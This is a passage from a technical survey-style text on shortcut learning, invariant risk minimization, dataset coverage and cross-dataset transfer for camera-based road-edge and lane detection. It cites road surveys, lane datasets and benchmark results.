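A real network can use both cues, but if it always follows grass when they point to different places, it gives the same answers as a detector that uses grass alone, and the threshold stays at one sixth. It does better if it recognises whether there is a verge, then follows grass where there is one and texture where there isn't. That rule has a training accuracy of 0.98 − 0.08*f*, which is higher than that of either cue alone whenever some but not all of the training images lack a verge.

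| Training images without a verge | Grass alone | Texture alone | Cue chosen by whether there is a verge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98.0% | 90.0% | 98.0% |
| 5% | 95.6% | 90.0% | 97.6% |
| 15% | 90.8% | 90.0% | 96.8% |
| 25% | 86.0% | 90.0% | 96.0% |
| *Accuracy on new roads without a verge* | *50%* | *90%* | *90%* |

The number of training images matters here because the network needs enough examples without a verge to learn when to switch. If 1% of the images lack a verge, a set of 1,000 includes 10 such examples and a set of 100,000 includes 1,000. But if every image has a verge, the switching rule and the grass-only rule give identical answers throughout training, so the training loss does not favor the rule that works without a verge.

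Training may not find the better rule even when it is available. Lopez-Paz (2026), in *Against All Likelihood*, describes networks that learn a simple pattern for most of the training images and memorise the exceptions. His example is a classifier trained mainly on cows in green fields and camels on beige beaches. It learns to label green images as cows and beige ones as camels, memorises the few training images that contradict this, and then mislabels new cows on beaches. A road-edge detector could similarly memorise ten training images without a verge. Its training error would be zero, but its accuracy on new roads without a verge would be no better than without those ten images.

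### Using several environments to expose a shortcut

The reliability of a shortcut often differs from place to place, and pooling all the training images hides this useful information. Suppose two regions have equal numbers of images, but 5% of images lack a verge in one region and 20% in the other. The grass cue is correct in 95.6% of images in the first region and 88.4% in the second, or 92% overall. Texture is correct in 90% of images in both regions. A procedure that must pick one cue from the pooled images therefore still picks grass, while one that preferred cues of constant reliability would pick texture.

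*Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), by Martin Arjovsky, Léon Bottou, Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz, turns this idea into a training method, known as IRM. The engineer divides the training data into environments, such as regions. One part of the network, $\Phi$, extracts features, and another part, *w*, turns them into an answer. With $R^e$ for the average loss in environment *e*, the method solves

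$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \sum_e R^e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{such that } w \text{ minimises } R^e(\,\cdot\circ\Phi) \text{ in every } e$$

The constraint rules out features that need a different *w* in each region. In the illustration, the grass cue alone fails because the appropriate confidence in it is 95.6% in one region and 88.4% in the other. Texture passes, and so does grass combined with a feature that records whether there is a verge, because grass is right in 98% of verge images in both regions. IRM can therefore keep a useful cue if the network can also learn when the cue applies.

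The environments must differ in how often the verge is missing. If both regions had 5% of images without a verge and differed only in the weather, grass would be right in 95.6% of images in each and would look as dependable as texture. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this case in general terms and also lists too few environments as one reason such methods fail.

How many environments are enough? The original proof covers only linear models, and as *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2021) restates it, the number must exceed

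$$d-r+\frac{d}{r}$$

where *d* is the number of input dimensions and *r* is the number of independent features that $\Phi$ keeps. With ten dimensions and two features, that means more than 13 environments, and they must differ in a suitably non-redundant way. *Invariant Risk Minimization* calls the requirement pessimistic, since two environments were often sufficient in its experiments, but it offers no proof for nonlinear models such as deep networks.

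*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) sharpened the linear result for classification. There must be more environments than environmental features, which are features whose relation to the answer changes between environments, and a matching lower bound shows that roughly this many environments are necessary. If grass, hedges, fences, parked cars and pavement width each varied independently, five regions would not be enough, but six could be. There is no agreed list of such features for a photograph of a road, so an engineer cannot use the theorem to work out how many regions to visit.

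Even with enough environments, a training method can miss the stable feature. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) constructs a case where two environments contain all the information needed to identify that feature, yet the simplified version of IRM that people use in practice misses it. In *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) prove that in some problems an exhaustive search would find the stable feature from a modest amount of data, but no fast algorithm would. Their proof depends on an unproven but standard kind of assumption about hard computations.

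Zhou and colleagues also measure how different the environments are, using a separation parameter $\gamma$. In their setting, the number of samples needed grows as $1/\gamma^2$, so halving $\gamma$ quadruples the data needed. *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?* (2026) finds a trade-off between the number of domains, which are much the same as environments, and the number of samples from each. More domains reduce the samples needed per domain, but the guarantee depends on both numbers increasing. For a road dataset, this favours filming in many dissimilar places over filming one place for a long time or taking single frames from thousands.

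### Plain training against special methods

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) tested whether IRM and its rivals work in practice. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz were two of the four people who had proposed IRM. Their benchmark, DomainBed, contains seven image-classification datasets, each divided into domains such as photographs and sketches. They trained networks on all but one domain of a dataset and tested them on the remaining one. They compared eight special methods with plain training, which pools all the images and minimises the average loss. Every method used the same network, augmentation and number of tuning attempts. They trained 45,900 networks in total.

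Plain training averaged 67.0% accuracy, IRM 66.0%, and the best method 67.2%. No method beat plain training by more than about a point under any of the three tuning procedures. Plain training had the same variety of images as the other methods, so the experiment shows that special methods added little once the variety was there. Some people take the result as evidence against learning from several environments at all, but the experiment didn't test how well plain training would have done with fewer domains.

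In Colored MNIST, the dataset most like the grass example, how well a digit's colour predicts its label varies between domains. IRM and plain training both scored about 52% when Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tuned them on images set aside from the training domains. When they tuned on images from the test domain instead, IRM reached 70.2% and plain training 58.5%. IRM can therefore avoid a shortcut with the right settings, but tuning on images from the training domains favours settings that keep the shortcut, because those images contain it too. An engineer who tunes a detector on held-back images of familiar roads faces the same problem.

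Work from 2025 and 2026 has qualified this finding more than overturned it. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) cites a 2025 result in which ERM++, a more carefully tuned version of plain training, beat all recent special methods on DomainBed. It also notes that pooling should be at a disadvantage when the correct answer for the same input differs between domains. A model can then do better if it also receives information about the domain, which for road edges might be the country or the labelling convention.

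Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, ran a similar comparison on tasks that combine several kinds of input, such as video and sound. They trained 7,402 networks and concluded that special methods offered only marginal gains, but the gains they measured varied by task. The best special method for each task scored 66.6% against 65.6% for plain training in recognising speakers' sentiment, 64.9% against 59.8% in recognising actions in an unfamiliar kitchen from video and sound, and 78.2% against 69.9% in diagnosing motor faults under new operating conditions. The method that did best on the kitchen task came last on motor faults, below plain training. A network trained on data from the new operating conditions diagnosed 99.9% of the motor faults, so even the best special method closed less than a third of the gap between plain training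 and that network.

Lopez-Paz still argued in 2026 that models should learn what stays the same across environments, and that more data from the same distribution may only reinforce a bias. The benchmarks don't contradict this in principle, but they suggest that engineers can't count on a special training method to make up for conditions missing from the training images.

### New combinations of familiar conditions

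Importance weighting treats a missing combination like a missing condition. If the training set has gravel verges by day and kerbs at night, the weight for a gravel verge at night is still undefined. Covering every combination is infeasible, so it matters whether networks can handle combinations of conditions that appeared only separately in training.

Madan, Henry and colleagues tested this in *When and how CNNs generalize to out-of-distribution category-viewpoint combinations* (2020), using convolutional neural networks (CNNs), a standard type of image-recognition network. Each network had to identify an object and the camera angle. One dataset had 15,000 realistic computer-generated images of five car models from five ranges of angle, making 25 combinations. Another had photographs of six kinds of toy vehicle from six directions.

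For each dataset, Madan and colleagues set aside combinations of object and angle, one for each object and each angle, so that every object and every angle still appeared in training. They then built training sets that covered few or many of the remaining combinations. The total number of images stayed the same, so a set with more combinations had fewer images of each.

Accuracy on unseen combinations rose substantially as the training sets covered more combinations. Accuracy on familiar combinations fell somewhat, because the networks had to learn a harder task from the same number of images. A test on familiar combinations would therefore have favoured the less varied training set. Both trends held across several datasets and network designs, and the team checked that the gain on unseen combinations didn't come merely from training angles being closer to the test angles.

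Network design also mattered. Two separate networks, one for the object and one for the angle, did much better on unseen combinations than a single network that shared its layers between the tasks. On familiar combinations, the shared network was as good or slightly better. Doubling the width of the shared network didn't close the gap, so size alone doesn't explain the advantage of separate networks.

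Madan and colleagues attribute the success to specialised units inside the networks. They scored each unit for selectivity, which is how much more strongly it responds to its preferred object than to the others, and for invariance, which is how little that response changes with the angle. The specialisation score is the square root of the product of the two. For example, a unit with an average response of 0.8 to one car and 0.2 to the rest has a selectivity of (0.8 − 0.2)/(0.8 + 0.2) = 0.6. If its response to that car varies between 0.7 and 0.9 across angles, its invariance is 1 − (0.9 − 0.7) = 0.8 and its specialisation score is √(0.6 × 0.8) ≈ 0.69. As the number of combinations in training increased, both the scores and the accuracy on unseen combinations rose. This correlation doesn't prove that the specialised units caused the improvement.

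The result suggests that a road dataset can be useful without containing every combination of light, surface and marking, as long as each condition appears alongside many others. It probably applies better to some road conditions than to others. A car's identity and the angle of view are both visible in every combination, but darkness can hide the slight difference in texture between asphalt and gravel. A detector that relied on that difference by day would need another cue at night, such as the way headlights reflect from loose stones. It would not have learned that cue from images of gravel by day or kerbs at night.

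## What real roads contain and what training sets contain

To tell which conditions a training set lacks, an engineer has to compare it with the roads where the detector will run. Toyota had reason to study the edges of those roads because its systems for preventing drivers from drifting off the road relied on lane markings, which many roads lack. In *Research on Road Edges for LSS (Lateral Support System) Development* (2017), Fujishiro, Sherony and colleagues counted physical road edges in the United States and Europe. The team came from Toyota, Indiana University-Purdue University Indianapolis and the testing company IDIADA.

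### Road edges in the United States

The team generated 824,957 random road locations across all US states. Most fell on minor roads, so a simple random draw would have included few major ones. To include more, the team sorted the locations into 1,600 groups by state, eight classes of road and four levels of population density. They drew one location from each group in turn, skipping any that had run out, until they had 44,000. They obtained Google Street View images for 24,762 of these. Trained operators then labelled the edge type, the materials on and off the road, the season and the weather.

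This kind of sampling deliberately over-represents rare kinds of road, so the raw counts need correcting. Let $w_i$ be the length of road that location *i* stands for. The share of edge type *k* is then

$$\text{share}_k=\frac{\sum_{i\in k} w_i v_i}{\sum_i w_i v_i}$$

where $v_i$ is 1 for a share of road length, or the average daily traffic at that location for a share of traffic.

| Edge type | Share of road length | Share of traffic |
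|---|---|---|
| Grass | 55.5% | 48.8% |
| Kerb | 25.2% | 20.1% |
| Vertical boundary, such as a wall, concrete divider or metal guardrail | 6.7% | 22.2% |
| Other | 12.6% | 8.9% |

Roads with vertical boundaries carry about 3.3 times the average traffic, calculated by dividing their share of traffic by their share of road length. Fujishiro and colleagues suggest that this is because such boundaries mainly line busy roads such as interstates. A company that records customers' ordinary journeys would therefore capture roughly three times as many walls and guardrails as one that sends a survey car evenly over the network.

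Some of the traffic figures are estimates or assumptions. A federal database supplied counts for 19,074 locations, mostly on larger roads. The team estimated another 3,000 by hand from traffic maps and assumed that the remaining locations had about as much traffic as similar roads.

A larger problem is that the labelled locations represent only 36.8% of the road length in the full sample of 44,000. The overall share of grass edges could be anywhere from 20%, if none of the remaining length had them, to 84%, if all of it did. Fujishiro and colleagues note that Street View images come mainly from urban and suburban areas. The survey therefore probably overstates the share of kerbs, which are less common in the countryside, and may have missed much of the dirt and gravel.

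### Edges along European routes

For Europe, the team planned 60 routes covering 20,881 km in 19 countries and examined a Street View image every 10 km, or 2,022 in total. Grass formed the edge in 31.6% of the images and a guardrail in 26.1%. These figures aren't comparable with the American ones, because 46.8% of the points were on highways and 45.4% on other main roads, with only 4.7% on rural roads and 3.2% on urban ones.

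Grass made up more than half of the edges in the Netherlands and the United Kingdom, while in Italy and Spain grass was less common and guardrails made up more than 40%. These shares come from small samples. The 773 km of Dutch routes would have yielded about 77 images, and a share near 50% from 77 independent images has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way. The contrast between countries with mostly grass and countries with mostly guardrails is therefore more reliable than any exact ranking.

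Fujishiro and colleagues also rated 63.9% of the European edges as clear enough for a camera to recognise. This figure is a judgement from Street View images, not a detector's success rate. Google takes those images mostly by day, so the figure is weak evidence of how clear the edges are at night.

In February 2016, the team drove a car with three cameras for about 11,500 km through 12 countries, including Germany, which the Street View routes had left out. The recordings show which kinds of road edge are difficult, but not how common each kind is, because the driver pressed a button whenever a scene seemed relevant. Grass and bushes sometimes blurred the edges of main and rural roads, and dirty snow in Sweden was nearly the same colour as the asphalt. Every country had narrow rural roads with vegetation beside them and no shoulder or painted line on the right.

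### How many crashes happen where there are no markings?

Fujishiro and colleagues justified detecting road edges partly with a claim that 36% of US road-departure crashes happen on roads without lane markings. They derived it from three shares that they credit to Kusano and Gabler (2012), in *Field Relevance of the New Car Assessment Program Lane Departure Warning*. Of the crashes, 91% happened on paved roads. Of those, 86% happened away from intersections and interchanges, and 81.7% of that group happened where there were markings. The product is

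$$0.91\times0.86\times0.817\approx0.64$$

and Fujishiro and colleagues treated the remaining 36% as crashes without markings. But a crash falls into that remainder if it fails any of the three conditions:

| Part of the remaining 36% | Share of all crashes |
|---|---|
| Unpaved roads | 9.0% |
| Paved roads, at intersections and interchanges | 12.7% |
| Paved roads elsewhere, without markings | 14.3% |

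Only the last group certainly lacked markings. Unpaved roads rarely have any, and adding them brings the total to about 23%. Many intersections have markings on the roads leading into them. If crashes at intersections involved marked roads as often as other crashes on paved roads did, the total would be about 26%. A quarter is therefore a better estimate than 36%, but it is still a large share for a system that detects only paint. Even where there were markings, a camera may not have been able to see them.

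Kusano and Gabler examined scene diagrams and photographs from 890 road-departure crashes to find out how well an official US test of lane-departure warnings matched real crashes. The test takes place in daylight on a straight road, but 42% of the crashes happened in the dark, and only 48% of departures were on straight roads. The test applied to 9% of single-vehicle crashes, and would have applied to 26% if it had included darkness and bends. So only about a third of the crashes that otherwise fitted the test happened in daylight on a straight road. A training set that contains only daytime images of straight roads would likewise leave out the conditions of the other two thirds.

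### What the lane datasets contain

The best-known public datasets cover a much narrower range of roads than the survey. The details below come mainly from *Datasets for Lane Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Gamerdinger, Teufel and Bringmann, 2025), which reviews 20 publicly available datasets.

| Dataset | Country | Roads | Light and weather | Images | Image size in pixels | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
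| TuSimple | United States | Highways | Day, clear | 6,408 | 1280 × 720 | Lane markings |
| CULane | China | Urban, rural, highway | Day and night, no rain or fog | 133,235 | 1640 × 590 | Up to four lane markings |
| CurveLanes | China | Urban, highway | Day and night, some wet roads | 150,000 | 2650 × 1440 | Lane markings |
| BDD100K | United States | Urban, suburban, highway | Day and night, rain, fog, snowfall | 100,000 | 1280 × 720 | Lane markings and drivable area |
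| KITTI Road | Germany | Urban | Day, clear | 579 | 1242 × 375 | Road area, and the vehicle's own lane in some images |

Of the 20 datasets, 17 consist entirely of real recordings. Seven come from China, five from the United States, two from South Korea and three from Europe. Gamerdinger and colleagues' summary table lists CULane under the United States, but its recordings come from Beijing. Two of the three European datasets have fewer than 600 images each. The third, PREVENTION, has 252,762 images from Spain, mostly of highways in clear weather. Nobody could train a detector on both Dutch grass verges and Italian guardrails with these datasets.

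Eight of the 17 datasets include night images, four include rain, and only BDD100K includes snowfall. None has snow covering the road. Three include rural roads: CULane, a French set of 116 images, and TVTLane, whose images are only 256 by 128 pixels. TVTLane is also unusual in covering two countries, adding Chinese urban and rural roads to TuSimple's American highways.

Among these datasets, size is a poor guide to variety. CurveLanes has more images than BDD100K but none with rain, fog or snow. It was made to provide examples of curved lanes, which appear in about 135,000 of its 150,000 images. SnowyLane, from 2025, adds snow-covered lanes, which the real recordings lack. Its 80,000 computer-generated images include three intensities of snow cover and a subset without snow, but they show only two-lane rural roads modelled on southern Germany.

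Some of the most varied collections aren't public, so most researchers can't use them to find out how much varying the cameras or countries would help. One of these, DSDLDE, has 33,323 images from the United States and South Korea, taken from several camera positions in clear weather, rain and snowfall, both by day and at night. Another, TTLane, has 13,200 images that about 200 drivers took with phones on their dashboards. A third, ELAS, covers three cities in Brazil.

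### What CULane's nine categories measure

CULane's test set separates difficult scenes from easy ones. Zou's *A Comparative Study of Multi-Model Lane Detection Methods* lists the test set's nine categories: normal, crowded, dazzling light, shadow, no line, arrow, curve, crossroad and night. Pan and colleagues report that the eight categories other than normal make up 72.3% of the dataset.

Zou ran Pan and colleagues' network and two newer detectors on all nine categories. The newer detectors also did worst where no line was visible, with F1 scores of 47.7 and 49.4. The better of the two, LaneATT, beat Pan and colleagues' network by 14 points in shadow but by only 6 where no line was visible. The crossroad category has no labelled lanes, so every detector gets an F1 of zero there, and only the number of false lines is useful for comparing them.

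The categories have two limits as a measure of coverage. Pan and colleagues assigned each test image to a single category, so an image of an unmarked bend at night counts towards only one of the three conditions it contains, and the scores don't show how well a detector handles the combination. The categories also describe only the test images, so they don't show how many images of each kind the training set has.

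CULane's download page lists three folders of recordings for training and validation and three others for testing, each named after a different driver (CULane). This split keeps neighbouring frames of one video from appearing in both the training and test sets. But all six drivers drove in Beijing, so a high score is evidence only that a detector works with another driver on Beijing's roads. The next section covers how such detectors do on other datasets.

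### Labels for the road edge itself

Most of these datasets don't label the physical edge of the road. CULane's annotators drew in markings that had worn away, so its labels on an unmarked road show where a line ought to be. The annotators also left out any lane on the far side of a barrier, so a detector has to recognise barriers to score well on CULane, but it never has to report where they are.

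KITTI Road is better suited to road-edge detection, since the outline of its road area follows the road edge. It also covers unmarked roads well for its size. According to KITTI, 198 of its 579 images show urban roads without markings. But it is small, its images are alike, and the best detectors have little room left to improve on it. On marked two-way roads, the ten best entries score between 96.9% and 97.3% on a test set of 96 images. Differences that small don't show which detector would work better on a gravel verge or a road at night.

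Datasets made specifically for road edges are scarcer. The survey by Zhao and colleagues lists five. The Oxford dataset has images from a car in a single English city, another consists of aerial photographs, and the other three use laser scanners, label kerbs, and have between 5,200 and 7,100 frames each. Most of the lane datasets in the same survey have 100,000 images or more. Kerbs make up only a quarter of the road length that Fujishiro and colleagues surveyed in the United States. Grass, the most common edge in both of their surveys, has no comparable dataset.

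Two other sources partly fill this gap. R2S100K has 100,000 images with the road area marked, including roads with gravel, potholes, puddles and irregular surfaces. Zhao and colleagues describe it as extending road segmentation to unstructured environments. The map-based datasets nuScenes and Argoverse 2 label road boundaries, and most tests of physical-edge detection in new places use them. Gamerdinger and colleagues caution that projecting map lines into camera images requires the vehicle's exact position, and that any error in it shifts the labels.

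### Counting single conditions

Gamerdinger and colleagues tried to put a number on variety. Their diversity score for a dataset is

$$S=\frac{1}{11}\left(4\cdot\frac{E}{7}+4\cdot\frac{A}{4}+2\cdot\frac{L}{24}+I\right)$$

where *E* is the number of environmental conditions out of seven, such as night and fog, and *A* is the number of road settings out of four. *L* is the largest number of lanes visible in any image, and *I* is 1 for real recordings and 0 otherwise. With the values in their summary table, TuSimple gets 0.32, CULane 0.54 and BDD100K 0.74. They combined this score with others for size, labels, sensors and citations, ranked OpenLane, an American dataset of 197,788 images, first overall, and judged TuSimple and CULane no longer suitable for developing lane detectors because of their limited diversity.

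The score is a reasonable first check, but its weights are a matter of judgement, and it leaves out several things that matter at a road edge, including country, camera height and type of verge. It also counts each condition separately, so a dataset with rain only by day and clear weather only at night gets the same score as one that also has rainy nights.

### Counting combinations

Combinatorial coverage addresses this last problem. Researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) developed it for testing software, where most failures depend on one setting or a few acting together. A tester checks that every combination of two or three settings appears in at least one test, instead of trying every configuration.

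Suppose an engineer describes each road image by one of 4 kinds of lighting, 5 states of the markings, 6 types of edge and 3 cameras. There are 4 × 5 × 6 × 3 = 360 full combinations. The number of pairs is much smaller:

$$4\cdot5+4\cdot6+4\cdot3+5\cdot6+5\cdot3+6\cdot3=119$$

Every image contains six pairs, such as night with a gravel verge and night with a lorry's camera. The 30 pairs of marking state and edge type each need a separate scene, but the engineer can choose the lighting and camera for each one so that all the other pairs appear as well. Thirty scenes can therefore cover all 119 pairs, though they include only 8% of the full combinations.

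In general, *t*-way coverage is the number of combinations of *t* conditions that appear in the dataset, divided by the number possible. Take a generous version of a typical lane dataset, with every marking state and every edge type in every combination, but only one kind of lighting and one camera:

| Conditions counted together | Possible | In the dataset | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 18 | 13 | 72% |
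| Two | 119 | 53 | 45% |
| Three | 342 | 71 | 21% |
| Four | 360 | 30 | 8% |

A dataset can therefore look fairly complete on a list of single conditions while most of the combinations are missing.

The same counting can compare a training set with the roads where a detector will work. If $S_t$ is the set of *t*-way combinations in the source and $T_t$ the set in the target, the share of target combinations missing from training is

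$$\frac{|T_t\setminus S_t|}{|T_t|}$$

Suppose the dataset in the table contains only daytime images, and the vehicle will also drive at night with the same camera. The target then has 65 pairs, and the 12 that involve night are missing from the training set, or 18%. A detector trained on both day and night images but used only by day would have no missing pairs. This asymmetry is useful because a symmetric measure would give the same difference in both cases.

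### From coverage to errors

All of these counts depend on labels that most datasets lack. An engineer can't compute them from CULane's categories, because each test image belongs to only one category. Fujishiro and colleagues' operators labelled each Street View image by edge type, surface, season and weather, which is closer to what is needed. The choice of categories also affects the counts. If "night" is a single condition, a lit street and an unlit lane count as the same, and splitting night into lit and unlit lowers the coverage of the same images.

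A plain count also gives a rare pair as much weight as a common one, and it counts a pair as covered after a single image. The engineer can require a minimum number of images for each pair and weight the pairs by how often vehicles meet them. The American survey allows such weighting for edge type alone. Weighted by traffic, a training set with only kerbs would cover 20% of edges. Adding grass would raise this to 69%, and adding vertical boundaries as well would raise it to 91%. Weighted by road length, the three figures are 25%, 81% and 87%, so vertical boundaries add much less. Neither weighting reflects how dangerous an error is. Fujishiro and colleagues considered grass especially important because, unlike a guardrail, it doesn't stop a vehicle that leaves the road.

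Better coverage reduced errors in an experiment by Madan and colleagues, where accuracy on unseen pairings of object and angle rose with the number of pairings in training. The experiment was in effect a test of pairwise coverage with two factors, and it supports using coverage to decide which images to collect next. However, their networks classified vehicles instead of tracing edges, and the result can't be used to convert a coverage of, say, 45% into an expected F1 score on new roads.

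A coverage check can also miss a shortcut that depends on something the engineer didn't think to list, such as which side of Pomerleau's dirt road the ditch was on. An engineer who recorded only the lighting, markings, edge type and camera would have marked that road as covered in both directions.

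## Training on one dataset and testing on another

To test a detector on unfamiliar roads, engineers commonly train it on a source dataset, freeze its weights, and score it on test images from a different target dataset. They also train the same kind of detector on the target's training images, because a low score might only mean that the target is difficult. The gap between the two scores measures how much performance drops when the detector is trained on a different dataset. Most of these tests measure how well detectors find lane markings rather than physical road edges.

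### Between TuSimple and CULane

In the supplement to *Towards Weakly-Supervised Domain Adaptation for Lane Detection*, Zhou, Zhang and Beyerer (2024) trained five lane detectors on one dataset and tested them on another. They used TuSimple, which shows American highways in daytime, and CULane, which was recorded in Beijing and is more varied. The table gives the F1 scores.

| Detector | TuSimple test, trained on CULane | TuSimple test, trained on TuSimple | CULane test, trained on TuSimple | CULane test, trained on CULane |
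|---|---|---|---|---|
| CondLaneNet | 70.2 | 97.0 | 12.7 | 77.7 |
| CLRNet | 70.3 | 95.3 | 23.0 | 78.8 |
| LaneATT | 54.9 | 95.1 | 23.4 | 76.0 |
| GANet | 74.0 | 97.8 | 21.9 | 78.5 |
| CLRerNet | 69.9 | 97.6 | 31.1 | 81.1 |

On average, training on CULane instead of TuSimple lowered the TuSimple score by 29 points, while training on TuSimple instead of CULane lowered the CULane score by 56. The two datasets use different rules for matching lines, so the drops aren't exactly comparable. Some individual scores are also uncertain. For example, the false-line and missed-line rates listed beside CondLaneNet's 70.2 imply an F1 nearer 60. Neither problem is large enough to change which drop is larger.

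The detectors trained on TuSimple mostly failed by missing lines. LaneATT found only 14% of the lines in CULane, although two thirds of the lines it drew were correct. CLRNet's losses were largest at night, where its F1 was 2.9, compared with 77.5 for the version trained on CULane, and in shadow, where it was 5.6, compared with 77.4. These losses are unsurprising, because TuSimple has only daytime images in good weather. But CLRNet's F1 was also lower on CULane's normal roads, at 42.0 compared with 93.0, so the lack of night images can't be the whole explanation.

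### Whether a more varied source transfers better

The TuSimple and CULane results suggest that training on the more varied dataset works better. But CULane has 88,880 training images and TuSimple 3,626, so volume could also explain the difference. Comparing CULane with CurveLanes is fairer, because CurveLanes has a similar number of training images (100,000), but they come from several Chinese cities and show many more bends. CLRNet scored 80.7 on TuSimple after training on CurveLanes, about 10 points more than after training on CULane.

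On CULane's curve category, CLRNet scored 72.0 after training on CurveLanes and 68.2 after training on CULane itself. Zhou and colleagues repeated the comparison with three other backbones (the part of the network that extracts features from the image), and the CurveLanes version scored higher each time, by 2.9 to 4.6 points overall. It scored lower in every other category with an F1 score. Good coverage of bends therefore outweighed the disadvantage of unfamiliar cameras and labels only in the curve category.

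Ganeriwala, Bhattacharyya and Muthalagu (2024), in *Cross Dataset Analysis and Network Architecture Repair for Autonomous Car Lane Detection*, also tested transfer between CULane and CurveLanes. They used CondLaneNet and their own smaller version of it, ERF-CondLaneNet.

| Detector and study | CULane test, trained on CurveLanes | CULane test, trained on CULane | CurveLanes test, trained on CULane | CurveLanes test, trained on CurveLanes |
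|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLRNet, Zhou and colleagues | 66.7 | 78.5 | 61.4 | 75.2 |
| CondLaneNet, Ganeriwala and colleagues | 65.5 | 79.5 | 52.6 | 86.1 |
| ERF-CondLaneNet, Ganeriwala and colleagues | 69.2 | 75.1 | 33.2 | 84.7 |

All three detectors lost less performance when trained on CurveLanes and tested on CULane than in the reverse direction, but the difference between directions ranged from 2 points for CLRNet to about 45 for ERF-CondLaneNet. The size of this difference therefore depends at least as much on the detector as on the datasets.

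In a 2026 study, however, two detectors lost more accuracy going from a more varied dataset to a less varied one than in the opposite direction. For *Vision-Language Truck Driving Advisories Grounded in Provincial Rules and Forecast Risks*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) labelled 11,142 dashcam frames from a freight route through four Canadian provinces, including rain and night driving. They measured TuSimple accuracy, which is the share of labelled points that the detector finds. On the less varied TuSimple dataset, CLRerNet scored 52.8% after training on the Canadian images, compared with 96.2% after training on TuSimple. On the Canadian images, it scored 65.0% after training on TuSimple, compared with 86.8% after training on the Canadian images. Training on the other dataset therefore lowered its accuracy by about 43 points on TuSimple and 22 on the Canadian images. A second detector,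 built on features from a broadly pretrained network, lost less on both datasets, but its loss was also larger on TuSimple.

One possible reason is that the Canadian dataset varies the weather and light but not the camera setup. Its frames are 4:3 and TuSimple's are 16:9, so the lines can appear in different parts of the image. Jiang and colleagues did not test this explanation. They found that CLRerNet still scored 85.7% on Canadian roads when trained on a quarter of the Canadian clips. Removing three quarters of the clips therefore lowered the score by about 1 point, while replacing them all with clips of American highways lowered it by 22.

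### Adapting a detector with lane counts

When transfer fails, engineers can label images from the target, but tracing lines by hand is expensive. Zhou and colleagues proposed labelling only the number of lanes in each target image. A map such as OpenStreetMap may already include this number, or another vehicle with reliable sensors could supply it.

Their method starts with two copies of a detector trained on the source, called the teacher and the student. The teacher receives an unaltered target image, and its most confident lines become provisional labels. The student receives an altered version of the same image, perhaps blurred, rotated or with different colours, and trains to reproduce those lines. After each step, the teacher's weights move slightly towards the student's:

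$$\theta'_t=0.99\,\theta'_{t-1}+0.01\,\theta_t$$

where $\theta'$ are the teacher's weights and $\theta$ the student's. The student also keeps training on the labelled source images. An extra output that marks which pixels belong to a lane line helps both copies learn features that transfer.

Another loss term uses the lane count. It adds up the student's confidence in each line that scores above 0.5 and compares the sum with the correct count. Suppose an image has four labelled lines and the student's confidences are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.3. The four above the threshold add up to 3.0, which is less than four, so training raises them. If the correct count were two, training would lower them. The count doesn't indicate where any of the lines should be.

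The next table shows CLRNet's F1 before and after adaptation. The version that uses only target images has the teacher, student and pixel output but no lane counts.

| Source and target | No adaptation | Target images alone | Target images and lane counts | Trained on the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CULane to TuSimple | 70.3 | 84.8 | 86.9 | 95.3 |
| CurveLanes to TuSimple | 80.7 | 84.5 | 91.2 | 95.3 |
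| TuSimple to CULane | 23.0 | 43.0 | 47.2 | 78.5 |
| CurveLanes to CULane | 66.7 | 55.0 | 70.9 | 78.5 |
| CULane to CurveLanes | 61.4 | 62.4 | 64.1 | 75.2 |

When CLRNet was adapted from CULane to TuSimple, most of its gain came from the unlabelled images, and the lane counts added only 2 points. The counts added 12 points for LaneATT on the same datasets. Adapting CLRNet from CurveLanes to CULane with the unlabelled images alone made it worse. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to unreliable provisional labels, since a detector trained on CurveLanes often finds more lines than are labelled in CULane, and its confidence is a poor guide to which ones to keep. Adding the lane counts prevented this loss, though the comparison isn't exact because the version without counts also accepted less confident lines.

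No adaptation method made up for a narrow source dataset. Adapting CLRNet from TuSimple to CULane with lane counts raised its F1 on CULane's night images from 2.9 to 33.4, still less than half of what it achieved with CULane's own labels. The provisional labels come from a detector that initially finds almost no lines at night, so adaptation starts with few labels to learn from.

The counts also do little to correct a line's position. On CurveLanes, adaptation raised the score by 2.7 points when a match required an IoU above 0.5, and by 6.6 points when the threshold was lowered to 0.3. So some of the newly detected lines were in roughly the right place, but not close enough to pass the standard test.

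Zhou and colleagues tested the effect of mistakes in the map by replacing a growing share of the counts with random numbers. The method remained better than using images alone until about 30% of the counts were wrong, though this limit varied with the datasets and detector.

Detectors moved to TuSimple sometimes drew lines along road boundaries, tyre marks or changes in the road surface, and training with lane counts corrected this. The correction is right for detecting lane markings, but it is a drawback for detecting the physical road edge because the detector also learns to ignore that edge.

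### Forgetting the source dataset

Engineers who have labeled images from the target can fine-tune the detector by continuing its training on them. Khan, Ganeriwala and colleagues measured how this affects performance on the source in *Adapt, But Don't Forget* (2025). They trained CLRerNet on CULane, then fine-tuned it for three passes through either CurveLanes or AssistTaxi, a dataset of airport taxiways with a single line down the middle.

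Fine-tuning on CurveLanes raised the detector's F1 on that dataset from 64.4 to 80.0 but lowered its F1 on CULane from 80.4 to 68.7. Fine-tuning on taxiways instead raised the F1 on taxiways from 0.0 to 94.5 but lowered the F1 on CULane to 16.3, a much larger loss. A detector with a different backbone, trained on taxiways first and then fine-tuned on CULane, fell from 94.3 to 0.0 on taxiways. Losing earlier learning in this way is called catastrophic forgetting. ALVINN showed a milder form when it lost the ability to take bends after a long straight stretch.

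Khan and colleagues tried freezing most of the network and training only the head, the last part, which turns image features into lines. This gave an F1 of 76.9 on taxiways, but the score on CULane fell to 5.1, lower than after training the whole network. They suggest that the head adapted too closely to taxiways because it had to compensate for features that did not suit them.

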